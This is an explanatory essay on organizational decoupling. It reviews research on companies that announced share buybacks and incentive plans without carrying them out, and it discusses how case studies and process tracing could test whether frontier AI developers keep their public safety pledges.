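# Frontier AI developers' safety pledges and the organizational predictors of decoupling

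## Decoupling and the safety pledges in question

In the late 1980s, the boards of many large American corporations announced that their companies would buy back a stated number of shares. Westphal and Zajac (2001) found in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* that many of those companies then bought only a small part of that number, or none.

Organizational sociologists use the term "decoupling" when an organization publicly adopts a policy or program but does not follow it in practice. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made public safety pledges. They have promised resources for safety research, boards that can overrule the chief executive, access for outside testers, and a halt if a model turns out to be too dangerous. Research on stock buybacks and executive pay has found conditions under which companies are more likely to leave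 promises unfulfilled. It is less clear that the same conditions operate in AI companies, because there are only a handful of them and most of their promises are harder to measure than stock buybacks.

### Formal structure and daily work

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) set out the original argument. People who studied organizations up close kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody implemented, and inspections too vague to coordinate anything. These findings conflicted with the assumption of most theorists of the time that organizations have departments, written procedures and stated goals because these help to coordinate work. They also raised the question of why every organization has a formal structure if it does so little.

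Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt certain offices and programs to gain legitimacy. Over time, a society comes to expect any proper organization to have them, such as a personnel department, a research unit or a safety program. An organization that adopts them gains support, resources and some protection against charges of negligence, whether or not they improve its work. Meyer and Rowan called these shared beliefs "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking the results.

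An organization's formal rules are general, so they fit particular cases badly, and following them costs money. Enforcing them would disrupt the organization's operations or create a public record of its inconsistencies. The organization therefore keeps its formal structure but lets daily work go on much as before. Managers stop looking closely, inspections become ceremonial, and goals become "ambiguous or vacuous". In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients but avoid data on how many they cure. Insiders and outsiders both help sustain this because they find it easier to assume good faith than to check.

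Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be strongest where outsiders find the product hard to judge. A customer or a government can find fault with a car more easily than with a high school graduate. They grouped research and development units with schools, and AI safety research would seem to belong there too, since even specialists have trouble showing that a model is safe.

The theory grew out of qualitative work on schools and lacked a way to predict which organizations would decouple. To find predictors, researchers needed a numerical commitment that hundreds of organizations had made in roughly the same form.

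### Buybacks and incentive plans

One case is the share buyback, a program under which a company may repurchase its own shares. The board approves a written plan that typically gives the reasons for the purchase, the number of shares and the source of the money, and the company releases parts of the plan to the press. Investors tend to welcome the news, since they may take it as a sign that managers are confident about the company's future or will return spare cash to shareholders instead of spending it on acquisitions and perks.

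However, the plan does not specify when the company will buy back shares, and nothing guarantees that it will. Managers keep control of the company's cash when they announce a plan but lose some of it to shareholders when they carry it out, so they have a reason to delay.

A long-term incentive plan is a promise to reward top managers only if the company meets specific profitability goals over three to six years, a condition that traditional stock options lack (Westphal and Zajac, 1998, *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*). Here too, adopting the plan and using it are separate steps. A company can set up a plan and reserve shares for it, but the chief executive's pay doesn't change until the company makes grants under it. Most chief executives would rather not have their pay depend on targets. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*,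 studied 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that a substantial number adopted such plans and then used them little or not at all.

In both cases the company benefits when it announces and gives something up when it delivers, and the people who would lose most have a large say in whether it delivers. Outsiders could have checked whether companies followed through, but few seem to have tried. According to the 2001 buyback study, financial economists had published many papers on why the market reacted well to buyback announcements without considering that the purchases might not follow.

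### A measure of decoupling

Because a buyback plan names a quantity, anyone with the purchase records can score it. The implementation rate is the amount delivered divided by the amount promised, and decoupling is the remainder:

decoupling = 1 − (delivered / promised)

If a board authorizes the purchase of 10 million shares and the company buys 2 million, the implementation rate is 0.2 and decoupling is 0.8. The decoupling score ranges from 0, when the company delivers everything, to 1, when it delivers nothing. Westphal and Zajac used the decoupling score for a company's earlier plans and for the plans of other companies that shared a director with it (a board interlock). For their main outcome, they used the implementation rate itself, measured yearly over the five years after a board adopted a plan.

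A plan without a deadline is never officially late, so any score applies only to the date on which it is calculated. If the company in the example has bought 6 million shares by the fifth year, its score falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

The formula measures only whether a developer delivered what it promised. It does not distinguish a promise kept in spirit from one kept only to the letter, so a developer that gave outside testers a model two days before release would count as having delivered "external testing." It also does not measure whether the promised action did any good. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which an organization faithfully carries out a policy that achieves little. They consider the second gap more prevalent and more consequential today. Ali, Christin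 and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed people doing ethics work at technology companies and thought AI ethics was a good candidate for this second gap.

A developer could give its safety team every processor it had promised, score a perfect 0, and still release an unsafe model. This limits what the measure can show, but outsiders can sometimes establish whether a company did what it promised, and it is much harder for them to establish whether the work made its models safer.

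### What the developers have promised

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the usual examples of frontier AI developers. A safety pledge is a public promise by such a company to do, fund, permit or refrain from something for the sake of safety. Companies make many of these pledges alone, often in a safety policy, a published document that links dangerous capabilities (such as serious help with building a biological weapon) to the safeguards the company must then have in place. They have made other pledges jointly, at the prompting of governments.

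The first of the main joint pledges dates from 21 July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (reported by the law firm Hogan Lovells in *White House announces AI companies' voluntary commitments to address AI-related risks*). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024. The eight commitments included internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm, to find its weaknesses), protection of the files that contain a trained model, and public reporting on capabilities and risks.

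The two main rounds differed in which models they covered. The July signatories accepted the commitments for models more powerful than any the industry had released. By September, the wording covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. That made sense because the signatories now included companies like Adobe and Palantir, which are not frontier developers.

In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, outside London. Governments signed the summit's declaration, while several developers backed a plan for governments to test new models before release. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* describes the May 2024 summit in Seoul as a sequel to Bletchley. Sixteen organizations agreed there on 21 May to the commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others have joined since.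 The sixteen included xAI, which had not signed at the White House.

The Seoul text went further than its predecessors on when companies would stop developing or deploying a model. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, and to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to internal governance and to be transparent about implementation. If safeguards could not keep a risk below the threshold, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

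These joint pledges, and those that companies have made alone, fall into four types. Each type needs its own inputs to the formula.

| Type of pledge | Example | Delivered, against promised |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for safety teams | OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power | Computing power supplied, against the amount pledged |
| Powers for boards | Directors with a public-interest duty may dismiss the chief executive | Times the board could use its power, against times it had cause to |
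| Access for outside testers | External red-teaming under the White House commitments | Models that outsiders tested before release, against models the pledge covers |
| Conditions for pausing or withholding models | The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy | Times the company held back, against times the condition arose |

A pledge of computing power is most like a buyback because it specifies a quantity. A testing pledge at least allows a count of models. Promises about boards and pauses are harder to score because they are conditional. A developer that has never paused may have kept its word if none of its models has crossed the threshold, but until one does, there are no cases to score. The developer usually decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it partly controls the number of cases on which it is scored.

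### Failures of other kinds

An unkept promise is not decoupling if the company lacked the means to keep it. If a developer promises processors to its safety team and the supplier delivers none, every team goes short, and this is a capacity failure. If the processors arrive but the developer gives them to product teams, it had the means to keep its promise and did not, which is decoupling. The formula gives the same figure in both cases.

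Westphal and Zajac faced the same ambiguity with buybacks, because a price war, a lawsuit or an unexpected research project can use up the cash a company had intended to spend on its shares. They controlled for cash flow and liquidity, and argued that such events are probably unrelated to a chief executive's power and so unlikely to distort a pattern across hundreds of firms. That argument is reasonable for a large sample, but it does not work for half a dozen AI developers, where the only remedy is to find out where the resources went in each case.

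Ruling out a capacity failure does not prove bad faith. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where a firm's responses arose locally, without coordination across the company, the gap between policy and practice could be deliberate or could emerge without intent. A safety team that loses a small argument over processors every week may end the year with a fraction of its allotment, even though nobody decided to break the promise. This is still decoupling, whatever the motive, which outsiders can rarely establish.

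In open revision, the company publicly changes or withdraws a promise instead of leaving it in place unfulfilled. Meyer and Rowan discussed two similar responses among the alternatives to decoupling. An organization can admit that its structure does not match its work, or it can promise reform. They thought both had drawbacks, because either one concedes that the present structure is not what it should be. A developer that rewrites its safety policy in public makes some of the same concession, and it gives critics a text to compare with the old one. The fair way to score open revision is to hold the company to each version for as long as that version stood. But a company could withdraw a promise just before it would have had to act on it, and the score would not show this, so the date of a revision deserves as much attention as its content.

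Finally, some promises are too vague to break. The White House signatories "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that a company had not done so. Wang and colleagues found the wording of the commitments often vague and had to turn the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score any company. The Seoul text's "sufficient resources" is vague in the same way. Neither phrase specifies the promised amount that the formula requires.

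Meyer and Rowan would have objected to setting vague promises aside. They saw vague goals as one way organizations decouple, perhaps the most convenient, since a company that never says how much it will do can never fall short. The objection is a good one, because a record of clear promises, mostly kept, may make an industry that made few clear promises look better than it is. But a score for a vague promise would mostly measure how the scorer read it.

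### Four possible predictors

Research on corporate promises suggests, some of it more directly than the rest, four things that might separate the companies that deliver from those that do not:

- CEO power over the board: how far the chief executive can prevail over the directors whose job is to oversee management.
- Monitoring intensity: how closely outsiders can and do check whether the company is carrying out its promise.
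- Prior scrutiny: the public, legal or official attention that the company's conduct had drawn before the decision in question.
- Resource slack: resources beyond what current operations need, such as spare cash or computing power.

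## Statistical studies of share buybacks and executive incentive plans

In the research on incentive plans and buybacks, only one of these predictors, CEO power over the board, was proposed as a hypothesis. Westphal and Zajac expected companies with powerful chief executives to leave more promises unfulfilled, and they found this for incentive plans in 1994 and for buybacks in 2001. Their buyback study also includes each company's cash flow and the share of its stock owned by institutions, but only as control variables. These bear on resource slack and, less directly, on monitoring. The study has no measure of prior scrutiny. Better evidence on scrutiny and monitoring comes from studies of a disclosure rule for buybacks and of the enforcement of American air-pollution law.

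### Incentive plans that companies did not use

In their 1994 study of 570 corporations, Westphal and Zajac found that incentive plans were especially likely to be unused or barely used where the chief executive was powerful and where the company had previously performed badly. Early adopters were more likely to be serious about tying the chief executive's pay to shareholders' interests, while later adopters may have wanted the legitimacy of having a plan. In 2001, Westphal and Zajac reported that companies granted no shares under 54 percent of plans.

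The finding about late adopters fits Meyer and Rowan's argument about legitimacy. The finding about poor performance is harder to interpret because either of two motives could produce it. A struggling company may adopt a plan because its shareholders want to see reform, or it may leave the plan unused because its chief executive has good reason to fear pay that depends on profit targets.

Investors evidently did not penalize companies that left their plans unused. In 1998 Westphal and Zajac looked at 197 plans adopted between 1985 and 1991, 95 with grants and 102 without. They calculated each company's excess return, which is how much better its stock did than the stocks of companies with similar market risk. Over the two days around the announcement, the average was 1.85 percent for companies that made grants and 2.13 percent for companies that made none. Over about a year, the averages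 were 1.59 and 1.96 percent. The difference between the groups is too small to suggest that investors preferred unused plans. Companies normally announced a plan and its first grants in the same document, so a careful reader would have noticed that the grants were missing.

### How the buyback study worked

For the buyback study, Westphal and Zajac started with the large and medium-sized companies in the 1985 Forbes and Fortune 500 lists and kept the 412 for which they had complete data. These companies did not differ significantly from the rest in sales, stock returns or market-to-book value (market value relative to accounting value). The study covers 1985 to 1991 because there was a wave of buyback announcements in those years. Between September 1986 and December 1990, the 412 companies adopted 544 buyback plans, compared with 148 in the previous five years.

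The outcome is the yearly implementation rate, which is the number of shares a company bought in a year divided by the number available for purchase under its plan that year. The average was 9 percent. Because this is a yearly rate, the companies delivered more than 9 percent of what they had promised overall. A company that buys 9 percent of the original number every year has bought 45 percent after five years, and one that buys 9 percent of the remainder each year has bought about 38 percent. Both figures are close to the 43 percent that the companies had bought on average under their earlier plans.

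Purchases also varied widely. The standard deviation, which measures spread around the average, was 15 percentage points, much larger than the average itself. Because the rate cannot fall below zero, this means that many company-years had few or no purchases and some had a great many.

To measure CEO power over the board, Westphal and Zajac combined four facts about each company:

- How long the chief executive had served compared with the average director. A longer-serving chief executive knows the company better, and new directors tend to defer to experience.
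- What portion of the directors had joined after the chief executive took office. Chief executives usually have a large say in who joins the board, and directors may feel they owe some loyalty to the person who brought them in.
- Whether the chief executive also chaired the board. A chief executive who runs the meetings can more easily suppress dissent.
- How much of the company's stock the directors owned. Here a high figure counts against CEO power, because directors with many shares have votes of their own and more to lose.

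The index combines the four measures using principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of their variation as possible. It has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.06. Since the weights come from this sample, the index can rank the 412 companies, but a reader cannot use it to score any other company. It also describes a chief executive's position but gives little information about conduct, such as whether someone with a high score still listens to the board or someone with a low score dominates it by force of personality.

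Delivery can also be studied only among companies that adopted a buyback plan, and these may be an unusual group. If powerful chief executives agree to a buyback only when shareholders are close to revolt, they would be under more pressure than other adopters, and that pressure might make them deliver more than they otherwise would. A simple comparison of adopters would then make CEO power look less harmful to delivery than it is.

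Westphal and Zajac dealt with this by using a Heckman selection model, which has two stages. In the first, they used all 2,652 company-years in the sample, with and without plans, to estimate how likely each company was to adopt a plan in a given year. In the second, they looked only at companies with plans and estimated the implementation rate, with the result of the first stage as one of the explanatory variables:

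implementation rate = a + b × (CEO power) + c × (estimated likelihood of adoption) + effects of other variables + error

The coefficient b then measures the relation between CEO power and delivery among companies that were about equally likely to adopt a plan. The correction does not remove the bias if the first stage omits a factor that affects both adoption and delivery.

Westphal and Zajac measured the explanatory variables in the year before the purchases and updated them annually. If a dominant chief executive retired two years into a plan, the data for later years reflected the successor's position. This timing makes it less likely that the results reflect the buyback's effect on the balance of power, but an unmeasured trait could still have given a company both a powerful chief executive and a habit of not following through.

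Some companies may also have had a good reason to stop. A board that announces a buyback because the shares look cheap might buy fewer of them once the price has risen. Westphal and Zajac controlled for stock returns and market-to-book value, which should account for much of this, and neither had a clear effect on purchases. Their results also held when they looked at only the first two or three years of each plan, and when they excluded the 13 percent of plans that were tender offers. In a tender offer, a company invites shareholders to sell at a set price or within a price range, sometimes to fend off a takeover.

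### The size of the effects

Westphal and Zajac estimated four versions of the second stage. Model 1 is the simplest, because it has no terms for combinations of variables. In Model 1 the coefficient on CEO power is −0.004, which means that the yearly implementation rate falls by 0.4 percentage points when the index rises by one. Coefficients for different variables are hard to compare, because one unit of the index has nothing in common with a dollar of cash flow. The usual remedy is to multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its variable. For CEO power:

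−0.004 × 1.06 = −0.0042, or about −0.4 percentage points a year

The table shows the same calculation for the other relevant variables. For comparison, the average implementation rate is 9 percent a year.

| Variable | Coefficient in Model 1 (standard error) | Standard deviation | Effect of one standard deviation, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO power over the board | −0.004 (0.002) | 1.06 | −0.4 |
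| Buyback decoupling at companies that share a director | −0.020 (0.007) | 0.32 | −0.6 |
| Buyback decoupling at companies linked through a financial institution's board | −0.016 (0.008) | 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Incentive-plan decoupling at companies that share a director | −0.018 (0.007) | 0.35 | −0.6 |
| The company's own earlier buyback decoupling | −0.008 (0.005) | 0.39 | −0.3 |
| The company's own earlier incentive-plan decoupling | −0.010 (0.005) | 0.42 | −0.4 |
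| Cash flow per share | −0.002 (0.001) | 2.87 | −0.6 |
| Institutional ownership | −0.018 (0.008) | 0.21 | −0.4 |

These effects are small. Under a plan to buy back 10 million shares, the average company bought about 900,000 a year, and a company whose CEO scored one standard deviation above average on the power index bought about 42,000 fewer. Over five years, that difference adds up to roughly 2 percent of the plan, while the average company left more than half of its plan uncompleted. Most of the variation in how much of their plans companies completed must have come from something other than CEO power as the index measures it.

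The estimates are also not very precise. An effect is commonly called significant when its coefficient is at least about twice its standard error, and CEO power only just meets that threshold. Westphal and Zajac used a more lenient one-tailed test for the effects they had predicted, which CEO power passes more comfortably. That test is defensible when researchers have a theoretical reason to predict the direction in advance. Rounding adds further uncertainty. The cash flow coefficient is printed as −0.002, so the effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, and the table is not evidence that cash flow mattered more than CEO power.

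Model 1 may understate the effect of CEO power. The unadjusted correlation between CEO power and the implementation rate is −0.22. Multiplied by the 15-point spread in the implementation rate, this gives a difference of about 3.3 percentage points a year for one standard deviation of CEO power, eight times the figure from the regression. The control variables whose correlations Westphal and Zajac report are only weakly related to CEO power, so they can hardly explain a drop of this size. The adjustments for industry and for the similarity of one year to the next may account for some of it. This gap, which Westphal and Zajac do not discuss, makes the size of the effect less certain than its direction. Their conclusion that politics inside the company "predict strongly" how far it decouples fits the raw correlation better than it fits their regression.

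### Ties to other companies and earlier plans

Companies also bought fewer shares when their directors had seen other companies fail to follow through. To measure a company's exposure, Westphal and Zajac averaged the decoupling scores of all the companies that shared a director with it and had adopted a buyback plan in the past five years. They did the same for companies that shared no director with it but were linked to the board of the same financial institution, and they repeated both calculations for incentive plans.

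One standard deviation more exposure to buyback decoupling through a shared director was associated with 0.6 percentage points less delivery a year. Exposure to unused incentive plans had an effect of the same size, although incentive plans and buybacks have little in common beyond promising to make managers more accountable to shareholders. Links through a financial institution mattered for buybacks, but for incentive plans their effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

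Westphal and Zajac interpret this as learning. A director who has seen another board announce a buyback, win approval for it and buy nothing knows that it can be done. But a company that wants undemanding directors may recruit people who have already been undemanding elsewhere, and its decoupling would then resemble that of their other companies without anyone having learned anything. The links through financial institutions are harder to explain this way, because the companies do not share a director. Well-connected boards in general carried out slightly more of their announced buybacks than other boards, if anything, so the effect came from the records of the companies a board was connected to.

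The effect of these ties depended on the chief executive's power. In Model 4, which includes interactions between variables, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to buyback decoupling through shared directors was associated with about 1.1 percentage points less delivery a year when the chief executive's power was one standard deviation above average, and 0.3 points less when it was one standard deviation below. If directors pass on the knowledge that a promise can go unfulfilled, that knowledge seems to matter most where someone has both the desire and the power to use it.

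Companies that had left incentive plans unused in the past also carried out less of their later buybacks, by 0.4 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of past decoupling. This effect again depended on the chief executive's power. In Model 4, it was about 0.9 points under a powerful chief executive and close to zero under a weak one. Past decoupling was almost uncorrelated with CEO power, so it was not simply another sign of it. The chief executive or much of the board had often changed by the time of a later plan.

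Earlier decoupling of buybacks themselves was a weaker predictor, and on its own it had a significant effect in only one of the four models. Westphal and Zajac suggest that some companies hesitated to decouple buybacks twice in case investors noticed. They also report finding no sign, in separate work, that investors marked down buyback announcements even as evidence of decoupling accumulated.

*Repurchases, reputation, and returns* compares companies' past and current completion rates, meaning the share of an announced buyback that a company carries out. Companies with high completion rates in the past tended to have high rates again, and the stock market reacted more favorably to their new announcements. Companies that needed to repair a poor record were more likely to choose an accelerated repurchase, in which the company typically pays a bank that delivers most of the shares at the outset.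 Investors seem able to learn which companies keep their promises, at least when the promise is a number and the record is public.

The buyback study's closest measure of prior scrutiny is a company's earlier decoupling. It is a weak proxy, because a company could leave one plan after another unfulfilled without attracting attention, and Westphal and Zajac thought that most investors of the period were not checking. Their result shows that decoupling persisted, but not what happens when someone exposes it.

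### Cash and institutional owners

Companies with higher cash flow per share bought back fewer of the shares they had promised to buy. This suggests that a shortage of cash was not the main reason companies broke their promises.

Westphal and Zajac do not mention this result in their discussion, but it fits their theory that managers want to keep control of cash. Managers can use cash to make the company larger, which usually brings them higher pay and more prestige, so the more cash there is, the more they have to lose by carrying out a buyback. When choosing their control variables, Westphal and Zajac cited earlier arguments that low cash flow could prevent a company from buying shares and that high cash flow could make shareholders more anxious to see the money returned. The second argument explains why shareholders would want a buyback, but managers may not want one.

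Cash flow per share is a rough measure of resource slack. Westphal and Zajac calculated it as income before extraordinary items divided by the number of common shares. This measures a year's profit rather than spare money, and it depends partly on how many shares the company has issued. The quick ratio is a better measure of spare money because it compares cash, receivables and easily sold securities with the bills a company must soon pay. Its coefficient was also negative, though it shrank in the fullest model, while the coefficient on cash flow stayed at −0.002 in all four models. Neither result supports the idea that companies with more resources keep more of their promises.

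In both the buyback and incentive-plan studies, companies delivered less where the person in charge had more to lose, which may matter more than how rich the company was. A buyback takes cash from the company, and managers of a profitable company have more of it to protect. An incentive plan puts the chief executive's own pay at risk, and the risk is greatest when profits have been poor. That would explain why companies with poor past performance used their incentive plans less, a result that seems at first to conflict with the buyback study.

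The other unexpected result was that companies with more institutional ownership delivered less. Pension funds, banks, mutual funds and similar investors held 32 percent of the stock of the average company in the sample. A company where they held 21 percentage points more, which is one standard deviation above average, delivered about 0.4 percentage points less a year. These investors should have been the most likely to check whether a company had bought the shares it promised to buy, since they have professional staff and campaigned for better corporate governance in the 1980s.

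Westphal and Zajac suggested that large holdings may leave institutions "more susceptible to symbolic corporate policies". An investor with a big stake cannot sell quickly without driving down the price, so it is financially and psychologically committed to the company. It also wants to see the formal signs of good governance. Companies with many institutional owners may therefore adopt more of these policies to please them and then carry out fewer.

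This is plausible, but the estimate varies too much between models to be strong evidence for it. The coefficient shrinks from −0.018 in Model 1 to −0.015 in Model 3 and −0.010 in Model 4, where it is barely larger than its standard error. The models differ only in how they combine CEO power with the other predictors, so a robust effect of institutional ownership should not have shrunk this much. It is safer to conclude that large institutional owners did not make companies deliver more.

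Even so, the ownership figure is little help in measuring monitoring intensity, because it records only who held the shares. A pension fund that owned 5 percent of a company but never compared the company's share purchases with its buyback announcement was not monitoring whether it followed through. A test of monitoring needs a change in what outsiders could see or how often they looked.

### Disclosure rules and official inspections

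In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission changed its rule on companies' purchases of their own shares. Companies now include a table in their quarterly filings showing how many shares they bought each month and how many more their buyback plan allows. Before the change, investors had to piece together a company's purchases.

Bonaime (2015), in *Mandatory Disclosure and Firm Behavior*, compared share buybacks before and after the change in disclosure rules. After the change, companies announced significantly fewer buyback plans, and the plans were slightly smaller, but completion rates rose significantly. The stock market also reacted more favorably to the announcements, even after she controlled for differences between companies, which suggests that investors found them more believable.

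*The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure on Open-Market Stock Repurchases*, an article in the Berkeley Business Law Journal, gives figures for the size of the change. According to LeCompte's summary of the evidence in *Increased Reliability for Buyback Announcements?*, companies that announced 365 buybacks in 2004 had completed 80.3 percent of them on average after 20 months, compared with 62.6 percent in studies of earlier years. The proportion of companies that finished the whole program rose from 41 to 60 percent. The rise of almost 18 percentage points in average completion is much larger than the effects in the 2001 study, but the two are not directly comparable because the rise covers a whole program and the 2001 effects cover a single year.

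The earlier completion rate of 62.6 percent also needs some caution. It is far above the 43 percent for companies in Westphal and Zajac's sample under their earlier plans, though both figures are from before the rule. Samples, periods and counting methods evidently affect the rate a great deal. Part of the improvement after 2003 could come from comparing new buybacks with old ones that other researchers had selected and measured by their own methods.

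Bonaime raises a different objection to her own results. The rule applied to every company at once, so she had no comparison group of similar companies without it. Her evidence is consistent with an effect of disclosure, but she cannot separate that effect from those of other changes in the economy after 2003 that could have affected buybacks. If profits had risen at the same time, for example, companies might have bought more of their own stock under any rule.

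Because the number of plans fell, a higher completion rate does not necessarily mean that companies bought more shares. Suppose ten companies each announce a buyback of 10 million shares, and five buy all of them while five buy none. The average completion rate is 50 percent. If a disclosure rule then persuades three of the companies that would have bought nothing not to announce, the average rises to 71 percent (five of seven), though nobody has bought an extra share. Bonaime interprets the combination of fewer announcements and higher completion as a decline in false signaling, which is an improvement for investors. For someone who wanted the shares bought, it would be an improvement only if some companies also bought more than they otherwise would have. A fair test of monitoring therefore has to count the promises as well as the percentage kept, because the completion rate can rise through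 either fewer empty promises or more buying.

More recent work suggests that disclosure changes how companies use buybacks, not just what they announce. Companies sometimes repurchase shares to raise their reported earnings per share, and they may cut jobs, investment or research to pay for it. According to *Mandatory Disclosures and Opportunism* (2025), disclosure requirements significantly reduced both this use of buybacks and the accompanying cuts. This outcome is different from completing a promised buyback, so the result supports Bonaime's only indirectly.

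*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) covers US industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these facilities had committed to regulating themselves, and Short and Toffel investigated when that commitment led to better compliance with the law. This question is similar to the one about buybacks, except that a regulator could inspect and punish the facilities.

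Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators heavily monitored both them and their competitors. If compliance is expensive, monitoring competitors could matter because a facility that keeps its commitment loses less when its rivals cannot easily break theirs. Follow-through was also better among facilities that had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel's explanation is that managers who volunteer may believe in the commitment, while those who sign under threat may only want the threat to go away.

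The result about threats may also arise because regulators presumably threaten the facilities they trust least, which might have followed through less anyway. Short and Toffel still think self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement, and Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, reports a good deal of evidence for the value of penalties in general. For voluntary promises in particular, being watched seems to be what matters. Short told Ruvinsky that activists could be "another source of surveillance". This goes beyond the study, which concerned regulators with legal powers of inspection.

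This is much closer to monitoring intensity than institutional ownership was, because it concerns what regulators did. It also helps explain the weak results for pension funds and banks. They had a stake in the promise, but the 2001 study gives no sign that they regularly checked it, and checking took some effort before 2003. Inspectors, by contrast, had a duty to check and a right of access.

Short and Toffel's one result relevant to prior scrutiny is that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments. This agrees with the finding that companies that had left incentive plans unused later neglected their buybacks. But facilities with poor records also tend to have faced more scrutiny, because inspectors visit and newspapers write about facilities that break the law. If scrutiny improves conduct while a poor record predicts worse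 conduct, a simple comparison of scrutinized and unscrutinized companies could show a positive effect, a negative effect or none. Separating the two would require comparing companies with similar records, only some of which had drawn attention.

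## How a few company cases can test these predictors

There are too few frontier AI developers for a statistical comparison like Westphal and Zajac's, which covered 412 companies. Only 16 companies signed the White House commitments, and some of those do not train frontier models. A regression on 16 companies would usually miss a correlation as strong as the one between CEO power and buybacks. Case studies can still test the four predictors, because a single case contains dates, memos and testimony that a regression leaves out.

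### How many companies a correlation needs

A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things have no linear relation. Even if CEO power had nothing to do with delivery, a small sample would rarely give exactly 0. Researchers therefore ask how far r must be from 0 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The usual test, as University of Sheffield notes set it out, converts the r from n companies into a statistic t:

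t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 16 companies there are 14 degrees of freedom (n − 2), and t must be beyond 2.145 in either direction to pass at the 5 percent level. Solving for r gives the weakest correlation that passes:

r = 2.145 / √(2.145² + 14) = 0.497

The University of Sussex's *Table of critical values for Pearson's r* also gives 0.497 as the significance threshold for 16 companies. With that sample size, the buyback study's correlation of −0.22 would give a t of only −0.84. With five developers, r would have to reach 0.878. Testing all four predictors together on 16 companies raises the threshold to 0.553, because each extra predictor uses up a degree of freedom.

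The number of companies needed to detect −0.22 depends on how often one is willing to miss it. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power, which means that a study would detect a real effect of that size four times out of five. The calculation first converts r (its sign does not matter) to a scale on which the sampling error depends only on the size of the sample:

C = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.22 / 0.78) = 0.2237

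N = [(1.96 + 0.84) / C]² + 3 = (2.80 / 0.2237)² + 3 ≈ 160

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent level and 0.84 to 80 percent power. With 16 companies instead of 160, the chance of detecting the correlation falls to about one in eight. Even 160 may be too few, because the regression in the buyback study gave a much smaller effect than the raw correlation. If the regression is closer to the truth, thousands of companies would be needed.

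The 160 observations also have to be independent. Ten promises from each of 16 companies would not be, because promises from the same company share a chief executive, a board and a bank balance. If half the variation in delivery came from differences between companies, the 160 promises would provide about as much information about CEO power as 29 independent ones (160 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)). Westphal and Zajac had the same problem with their 2,720 company-years, but they could correct for it because their data covered hundreds of companies.

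The test also assumes that the scores are normally distributed, with most near the average. Scores for safety pledges would probably bunch at 0 and 1, since a developer either gave testers a model before release or did not.

### Evidence from inside a case

Political scientists who study revolutions or decisions about war often have only a few cases too. One of their methods is process tracing, which means looking within a case for evidence that bears on competing explanations. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, suggests starting with a timeline. A cause has to come before its effect, so if a safety team was short of processors for a year before the chief executive gained control of the board, that control cannot explain that year's shortage. This is the easiest check to carry out on an AI developer because dates are often public even when motives are not.

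Two of the tests that Collier describes are especially useful. Failing a hoop test rules out an explanation, but passing does not prove it. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly confirms an explanation, while failing weakens it only somewhat.

Collier illustrates both with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", about the death of the racehorse trainer John Straker. The night Straker died, someone drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in a curry, and only a member of Straker's household could have put the curry in his food. The main suspect, Fitzroy Simpson, did not belong to the household, so the theory that he killed Straker fails a hoop test. The curry is also a smoking gun for the theory that the chain of events began in the household.

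The same reasoning can separate a capacity failure from decoupling. If a developer blames a processor shortage for breaking a promise to its safety team, but its product teams got all the processors they requested, the shortage explanation fails its hoop test. Minutes showing that the directors demanded the processors and the chief executive refused would be a smoking gun for CEO power. The absence of such minutes would be only weak evidence against it, because companies rarely publish them.

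Most evidence is weaker than this, and how much it proves depends on what the researcher already knows. Holmes finds an unusual surgical knife with the dead trainer, Straker. If the knife is odd enough, it establishes that Straker planned to harm the horse; otherwise it is only a hint. Similarly, resignations from a safety team may mean that the company broke its word, or that a rival offered more money. Several weak clues can add up to a strong case if they come from separate sources, but five articles about the same leaked memo should be counted as one clue.

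In a 2019 addendum, Collier endorses later work that treats the strength of a clue as a matter of degree. He also notes that competing explanations do not always exclude each other. This matters for the four predictors because a chief executive's power and a shortage of processors could both contribute to the same broken promise. Ruling out a shortage therefore does not show that the chief executive's power was responsible.

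### Kept promises as well as broken ones

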